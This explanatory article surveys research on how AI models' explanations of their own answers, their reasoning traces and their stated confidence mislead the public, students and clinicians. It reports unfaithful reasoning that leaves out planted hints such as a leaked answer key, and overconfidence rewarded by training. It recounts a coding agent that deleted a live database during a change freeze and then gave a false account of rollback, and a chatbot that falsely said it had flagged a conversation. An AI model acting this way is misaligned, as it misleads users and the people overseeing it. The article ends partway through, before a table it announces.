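# How AI systems' explanations of their own answers mislead users, and why the risk differs between the public, students and clinicians

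## What a self-explanation is and the ways it can mislead

AI systems built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually give reasons for their answers, often describe how they reached them, and sometimes state how sure they are. All such text is self-explanation. People use it to decide whether to act on an answer, so it can do harm when the reasons support a wrong conclusion, the description of the reasoning is false, or the stated confidence is too high. The risk differs between members of the public, students and doctors because they know different things and so notice different errors.

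In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public photographs of ordinary moles and of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, along with an AI system's diagnosis. The system wrongly labelled one dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer, as melanoma. One of the reasons it gave was "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just studied a short guide to recognising melanoma that listed asymmetry as the first warning sign, so the reason matched what they had learned.

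Two models produced that output. An image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, and asked it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V could not see how the classifier worked and was not asked to question the diagnosis. An explanation that a model writes once the answer is fixed is called an after-the-fact explanation, and the model that gave the answer can write one too. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in GPT-4V's explanations. The usual fault was citing warning signs that the photograph showed only partly or unclearly. The sentence about the two halves may therefore have been roughly true of the mole, but it was a poor reason to diagnose cancer and gave the reader no information about why the classifier had done so.

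Suppose a user gives a chatbot the same photograph. The chatbot mentions the uneven halves, says it compared the outline and colour with the usual warning signs, and ends with "I am 90% sure". This reply contains three kinds of self-explanation. The uneven halves are a reason for the answer, a fact that is supposed to be evidence of melanoma. The remark about comparing outline and colour is an account of how the model reached the answer. The percentage is a statement of confidence.

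A model's account of how it reached its answer can take several forms. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe three: a chain of written steps, a list of the input words that mattered most, and a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have changed the answer. A model that classed the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative might list "boring" as the most important word, or state that replacing it with "great" would have made the verdict positive. Many recent systems also write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text that comes before the answer and that users often see only in summary.

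Everyday language does not separate these kinds. "It is melanoma because the border is irregular" can mean that an irregular border is evidence of melanoma, or that the irregular border caused the system to output the word "melanoma". A reader who accepts the border as good evidence can easily assume that the system relied on it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". Plausibility therefore varies with the reader, while faithfulness does not. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a non-expert while a doctor recognises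 flawed reasoning.

Neither property settles whether the answer is right, which leaves four possible combinations.

In the simplest case, a model gives a right answer and a faithful explanation. For example, a model is asked how many apples John has left after giving away two of his five, and it answers three and writes out the subtraction. The explanation is faithful if the model used that subtraction to get its answer.

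A right answer can also come with an unfaithful explanation. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading 2025 models questions about images without supplying the images. The models described the missing images anyway, and on six standard tests they kept, on average, 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. A model may therefore answer a question about a chest X-ray correctly from the wording alone, then cite a shadow on an X-ray it never received. The reader wrongly believes that the answer is based on the image. That belief becomes dangerous when the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model could diagnose melanoma when the skin photograph failed to upload.

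Agarwal and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer with an unfaithful explanation. A model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the two options were swapped, it chose B again, which now read "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. The order of the options changed the model's answer, but neither explanation mentioned it.

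People most easily overlook the remaining combination, a wrong answer with a faithful explanation. For example, a parent might ask for the dose of a medicine given at 15 milligrams per kilogram, for a child who weighs 22 pounds. The model multiplies 22 by 15, answers 330 milligrams, and shows that multiplication. The explanation accurately records what the model did, but 22 pounds is about 10 kilograms, so the correct dose is about 150 milligrams. A nurse who reads the working will probably notice the missing conversion, but a tired parent may not. A faithful explanation only makes it possible for a competent reader to find the error.

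The answer about the mole was wrong, but nobody can tell from the text whether the stated reason was faithful. The classifier may have responded to the mole's uneven halves or to something else in the photograph.

### Claims about the world and claims about the model

A self-explanation can contain claims about the world and claims about the model, and the difference matters for every group of readers. A person with the relevant training can check claims about the world, such as that the halves of a mole do not match, that uneven moles are more often cancerous, or that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram. Medical training does not help anyone check claims about the model, such as that it examined the mole's border and that the border led it to the diagnosis.

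Even when an explanation makes claims about the world, checking each sentence is not enough. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated the reasoning that several models gave for skin diagnoses. Two of the models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, often scored near the maximum for factuality whether or not the diagnosis was right. An explanation can reach the wrong conclusion even if every statement in it is accurate, so the expert also has to judge whether the statements support this diagnosis for this patient, which in practice means examining the skin.

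Claims about the model are much harder to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83% of the time for after-the-fact arguments that one model had written for another model's answers, the highest rate for any type of explanation, and 56.5% of the time for the answering model's own reasoning traces. The participants had finished high school and were not experts, but subject expertise would not have given them a better way to tell which text came from the model that produced the answer.

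Researchers can test some claims about a model by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes, but a user who sees only one answer doesn't see that comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran this test with medical images. In 61% of the responses where the worst model tested made claims about the image, its answer stayed the same whatever the image showed.

Clinicians have the expertise to judge the medical claims in a system's explanation, but they are usually lay users, meaning people without expert knowledge of the matter in question, when it comes to its claims about the model. A radiologist may correctly judge that the reasons given for a diagnosis are medically sound but wrongly infer that the system looked at the scan.

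A statement of confidence such as "90% sure" is a claim about how reliable the model is. One wrong answer cannot refute it, because a model that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong. Only a long record of answers shows whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, compiled such a record for three models and found their confidence ratings poorly calibrated. A dermatologist can reject a model's diagnosis on the spot but would need that kind of record to reject its stated confidence.

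### How experiments measure the harm

To test whether explanations mislead people, researchers give participants questions with AI answers, some of which the researchers know are wrong. Typically, one group sees only the answers and another also sees explanations. The researchers then count the answers each group accepts.

Acceptance of right answers is the share of the AI's right answers that participants go along with, and acceptance of wrong answers is the share of its wrong answers that they go along with. Going along with a wrong answer is overreliance. Someone who follows the AI whether it is right or wrong shows deference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines error recovery as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants reject and replace with the right one. This is stricter than rejection alone, because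 a person solving a puzzle with eight options can reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose a different wrong one.

Palod and colleagues add a measure that starts from the answers people accepted:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Suppose an AI gives 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong, and a typical reader in each group responds as follows.

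| | Bare answer | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong answers replaced with the right one | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False trust | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

With the explanation, the reader accepts six wrong answers instead of four and corrects fewer of the wrong answers. The explanation still seems to help, because false trust falls and the reader judges 13 of the 20 answers correctly instead of 11. But false trust falls only because the reader accepts so many more right answers. The experiment by Palod and colleagues produced a similar pattern. The bare answer had the highest false trust of any condition, at 47.3%, but participants accepted more of the wrong answers when they also saw an explanation that argued only for the answer (58.0% against 54.2%).

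False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, *r* the acceptance of right answers and *w* the acceptance of wrong ones, then

False trust = (1 − *p*)*w* ÷ [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*]

The reader with the explanation has *r* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6. If the AI is right half the time, this gives the 40% in the table. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same reader's false trust drops to about 7%, even though the reader is just as easy to mislead. False trust rates from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the AI was about equally accurate in both.

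A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI was not misled by it if they had already settled on that answer. To identify such cases, many experiments record participants' own answers before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Researchers can therefore distinguish people who abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's from those who were wrong from the start.

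Trust ratings, though easy to collect, measure a person's attitude to the system as a whole, while the harm depends on which answers the person accepts. Two people can give the same rating even if one accepted mostly right answers and the other mostly wrong ones. Ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants' reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the AI's advice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up content, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on AI heavily.

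In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss four questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, the assistant argued against a correct answer the participant had given. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the assistant's record affected how deceptive they rated it but had no clear effect on whether it persuaded them. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

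The assistants in that experiment were wrong because the researchers had instructed them to be. An operator, meaning whoever sets up an AI system for others to use, could give the same instruction to deceive users. Such an operator knows which claims are false and can choose the topic and the audience, so the remedy is largely to control the operator. Nobody plans an ordinary misleading explanation. The system generates reasons for right and wrong answers by the same process, and no one involved knows which answers are wrong.

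The two cases are more alike in mechanism than in intent, because GPT-4V was also given a conclusion and asked to justify it when it explained the mole. Experiments with instructed assistants are therefore good evidence of how readers respond to a fluent argument for a wrong answer, but they cannot show how often an ordinary assistant will produce such an argument.

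## Why a model's account of its own reasoning can be false

When a user asks a chatbot "why did you say that?", the model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the original answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on the conversation so far. This process does not check what caused the original answer. It tends to produce an explanation that fits the conversation and resembles explanations in the training data. For example, people who explain a diagnosis of melanoma usually mention the lesion's borders and colours, so a model may mention them too, even if they did not affect its answer.

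In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes asking ChatGPT to revisit a conversation from the month before, in which it had supposedly urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The conversation never happened, but ChatGPT apologized for the advice.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's account of its own output is not an explanation in the sense AI researchers used before language models. Older methods such as LIME and SHAP run a model on many altered versions of an input and estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. These explanations may be crude, but they are based on measurements of the model. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation in another run. A true account of the mechanism would have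 to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the first output. If the model cannot access that information during the second run, its explanation cannot include it. Asking for the answer and the reasons in one message may improve the answer, but it does not connect the reasons to the mechanism. Sarkar calls the resulting text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside what it claims to explain.

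Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw. Although the lawyers knew how to look up a case, they were lay users of ChatGPT and mistook its second output for a check on the first.

The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the "if" clause. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the calculation for each new word can use intermediate results from earlier words, so some information about what produced the answer may reach the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use that information, and an apparent success can have an ordinary cause. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which researchers had reported that a model could correctly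 state its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A later experiment showed that the model's report followed the style of the text it had just written and not the actual setting, so anyone who read the text could have made the same guess.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations

A model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Each word of the trace becomes part of the input from which the model calculates its answer, so the answer may depend on a multiplication written there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to perform well. It also cites work in which models kept writing "performative" reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

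Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. The model may fix its answer as soon as it has processed the question, then write a justification. It may need to write a trace because each extra word allows more calculation, even though the words do not describe that calculation. Or the exact wording of the trace may carry information that no ordinary reader would notice. Each fault needs its own test, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports results for all three.

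The findings that developers do report are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent documentation shows unfaithful reasoning in all its models but less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that its reasoning traces are less faithful in some situations than those of an earlier model. It also lists many more tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete without writing any trace.

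Content can also disappear when a provider shows users only a summary of the trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined all 697 traces that led to a wrong answer on a set of counting problems. In 434 of them (62%), the visible reasoning did not yield the number the model gave. In some of these, the model described a calculation without doing it, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. Because some of the traces were paraphrases, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the original contained the missing arithmetic.

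### Planted hints

To show that an explanation leaves out a cause, researchers need to know a cause, so they usually plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues but did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

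Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that write long reasoning traces by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so users cannot take length as a sign that an account is complete.

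Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, most of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size made little difference.

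*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) comes closer to a user's situation by using the same data to test whether a hint that appears in the trace also appears in the visible answer. Young searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the trace contained a keyword and the answer did not. Both contained one in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although 93% of its traces did.

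| Content of the hint | Trace openly relies on the hint | Trace mentions the hint but the answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this option as the key | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 56.2% |
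| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The figures in the last column probably overstate the problem. The keywords include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand words may contain by chance. The prompt also told the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so a short reply could omit the hint without saying anything false. Still, a reader who sees a scientific argument for option C and nothing about a leaked answer key will misunderstand why the model chose C.

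The rates in the first column depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second method accepted any matching phrase and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models, which gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second, because nearly every trace named the professor but about half then argued for the answer on other grounds. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard and changes to the model may account for the gap. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is. Across all these variations, though, models sometimes left out a cause that demonstrably changed their answer.

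*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found the same omissions with naturally worded questions that contained no planted cues. Some models had systematic biases that never appeared in their written reasoning, and some reached solutions through plainly illogical shortcuts. Models built to write reasoning traces did better than others but still showed both faults.

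### Asking what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a list of reasons because it contains a prediction. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have led to a low-risk rating, and the model's answer is a blood pressure of 110.

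The explanation is *valid* if the model answers "low risk" when given the same patient with a pressure of 110 in a fresh conversation. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough. Suppose the model's rating switches at 120. Then 120 is the only answer that is both valid and minimal. An answer of 130 is invalid. An answer of 80 is valid, but the doctor learns very little from it because it is far past the point where the rating changes.

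Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, that contained every combination of a few features, so that they could find where the models' ratings switch. They had seven models classify every case and asked each model for counterfactuals. With no further instructions, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals but made very large changes. When asked what would bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals were minimal.

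Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would work. The models now often made changes too small to alter their answers. On the income data, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36%, and even then only 14.9% of counterfactuals across the three datasets were the smallest that worked. A doctor who asked how much lower the pressure would have to be would often get a number at which the model still answered "high risk".

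Even a valid answer would describe only the model, but a patient could easily misread it to mean that lowering their blood pressure to 120 would prevent heart disease.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared counterfactuals with extractive explanations, which list the most important input words, using models of very different sizes on three classification tasks. The extractive explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match what drove the models' decisions, and Randl and colleagues describe them as the model's "guess" based on its training data. The counterfactuals were sometimes invalid too, but they could be checked. The researchers had the model write several varied counterfactuals and ran each one through the model to see whether the answer changed. This check relies on the model's observed behaviour rather than its account of itself.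 If each attempt had a 36% chance of being valid, independently of the others, five attempts would produce at least one valid counterfactual about 89% of the time.

Larger models have since improved at the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), their edits changed their own decisions more often, and they increasingly edited the words a person would have considered important. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to human judgement but less likely to change the decision. A company that tuned its prompts until users liked the explanations could make the explanations less faithful without noticing.

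### Objections to the tests

Several researchers doubt that these tests measure faithfulness at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that searching a trace for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. It also argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to consider option C, after which it works through the chemistry and settles on C for the reasons it gives. The trace is then incomplete but not invented. That is a fair defence of the trace, but the user still does not learn that a different remark in the question would have produced a different answer.

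Herrewijnen and colleagues raise three more general problems with faithfulness tests, most of which change the input and compare the outputs. First, a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Second, its answer can depend on details that no reader would think important, such as a missing comma, or on whether it was asked for an explanation. Third, the model may rely on general knowledge when the tester removes part of the input. If an explanation cites the word "boring" and the model still calls the film review negative after the word is deleted, the explanation may have been false, or the model may have predicted the answer from the remaining words.

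These objections count against a verdict based on one run, but less against experiments that measure the instability. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), raise the deeper objection that tests of this kind check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and do not examine its inner workings. This is true, and it limits what a good result can prove, but a bad result is still informative. If a model's explanation is that a blood pressure of 130 would have changed its answer, and the model then gives the same answer at 130, it has misdescribed its own behaviour, whatever went on inside the model.

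Tests that use planted hints also yield fewer cases to examine as models improve, because the hints change the models' answers less often. A fall in the number of false explanations may therefore mean only that the hints affect fewer answers, not that the explanations have become more accurate.

### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, designed a test to avoid that drawback. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had a model judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share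 of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

Score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictor was right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Randomness, the first of Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections, explained only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have scored 77.8%, but the actual score was 35.6%.

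The researchers also replaced each explanation with one that an unrelated model had written for the same answer, and scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from what any competent model could have written after seeing the question and the answer. Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves therefore looks too strong, though Sarkar seems about right to suspect that most of a self-explanation is a guess an outsider could make.

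Some explanations were also much more misleading than the average suggests. Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A user who read only the first reply would have wrongly concluded that the model consistently followed the principle it cited.

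Studies of introspection test more directly whether models can report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an inserted thought and named it correctly. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers suspect was embellishment. A single reply may therefore combine a correct report with an invented detail in the same tone, and a user cannot tell which is which.

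Training seems to make models' accounts of themselves more accurate. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models could state how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision, and that training improved their accuracy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model trained to describe its own internal workings generally did so better than another model trained to describe them, even a more capable one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage follows from the architecture and isn't introspection in the psychological sense, because a model works with its own internal representations while another model must first translate them. Whether it counts as introspection matters less to users than whether the explanations are accurate, and accuracy gained through special training, on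 questions whose true answers researchers already have, may not carry over to a chatbot explaining a diagnosis.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for such privileged access as mixed. It cites the experiments of Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Matching human explanations is therefore a lower standard than it seems. But people have much more experience of how other people rationalise than of how chatbots do.

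### Users misled by a system's account of itself

In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to Replit's guide, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes, so the agent had misdescribed the product it was part of. Lemkin later said he should have challenged it.

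The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, which is the sort of reason a person might give after deleting a database. Lemkin could test the statement about the rollback by attempting one, but he had no comparable way to test the claim of panic.

In August 2025, users asked the chatbot Grok about an even less accessible event, the brief suspension of its account by X, the social network that hosts it. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reported one of them, that X had acted after Grok accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and noted that there was no official explanation. The answers could not all be true, but a user who asked only once had no other answer to compare. Grok may have looked like a witness because the suspended account was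 its own, but others made the decision, and nothing in the reports suggests that Grok had a record of it.

The stakes were higher for Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur who had begun using ChatGPT for emails and other work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full record of Brooks's conversations. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing delusions and causing psychological distress, although it had not (Fortune, 2025). Brooks could not see inside OpenAI's systems to check this claim, and a person who believes that a report has reached the company has a reason to wait for a response instead of looking for help elsewhere. Brooks later sued OpenAI (*Amended Complaint*, 2025).

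## How unwarranted confidence gets into the wording

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%. It is well calibrated if 90 of the answers are right, but if only 70 are right, its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

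Researchers often combine such gaps into one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If the chatbot gave another 100 answers at "60% sure" and 50 were right, that band would have a gap of 10 points, and the expected calibration error would be 15 points. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same score.

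A model can be well calibrated without showing users which answers to doubt. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the figure is the same for right and wrong answers. To separate them, the model also needs discrimination, meaning that its right answers tend to come with higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published AUCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. With discrimination this limited, in the paper's example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half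 of its right ones.

### Internal, stated and inferred confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, including the letters A to D. If C gets 46%, that is the model's internal probability for C. For open questions, researchers can ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it gives the word "true". Chatbots do not normally display these numbers.

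Stated confidence is text, such as "90%" or "almost certainly". The model writes it the same way as the rest of the reply, so it may not match the model's internal probability. Inferred confidence is the reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It can depend on the reply's tone, length and detail as well as on any stated figure.

A model's internal confidence in an answer can differ widely from the confidence its explanation conveys. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives its answer an internal probability of 46% but writes an explanation that leads a reader to put the chance at 95%. An explanation can have this effect without mentioning confidence, because several sentences of fluent reasoning without a "perhaps" are enough to sound sure.

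### How training rewards overconfidence

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, show mathematically why this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, correcting them would improve its predictions, so training pushes the model towards that correction. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output they want. OpenAI found that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this second stage and less closely after it.

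A model with calibrated internal probabilities can still word its answers with unwarranted confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model's uncertainty was visible only when the replies were compared.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance that a guess is right is *p*, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right improves the expected score. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, guessing would earn *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 90%. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined,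 nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

This explains why a model gives an exact date instead of declining to answer, but it only partly explains the confident tone, because a test that checks only the chosen letter gives the same mark to "C" and to "C, but I'm guessing".

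Training on human preferences affects tone more directly. Developers ask raters to compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. An invented answer can then score higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters also prefer replies that agree with them, so a chatbot trained this way could falsely reassure a user who has already settled on a wrong answer.

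Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preferences may affect length too, because people tend to like long, detailed explanations. Their other hypothesis is that once a model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is text that supports C, so the explanation sounds surer than the model's internal probability warrants. They compare this to people who overrate an option after choosing it. They tested neither hypothesis, but the second would apply especially to explanations written after the answer.

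A system can lack knowledge without making confident false claims. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", though it would be of little use as a chatbot. They are replying to the view, held by some researchers, that false statements are unavoidable. One argument for that view is a proof by Xu and colleagues, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, that no language model can be free of false statements on every possible input.

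### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% therefore adds 0.81 to the total and a wrong answer at 30% only 0.09, so lower scores are better.

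Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 tended to state too little confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among Google's newest models at the time. It was severely overconfident on questions about physical scenarios and the exact wording of well-known books.

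Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random and always giving a probability of 25%. A poor score does not prove overconfidence unless the stated probabilities are also too high on average, as Flash-Lite's were. This is because the Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. A model that was right 70% of the time and always gave a probability of 70% would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.21.

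*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on a task that resembles office work. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one version the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Most of the models also took a simpler chart-reading test. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with Anthropic's Fable 5, using averages calculated from Sánchez's results for each confidence band.

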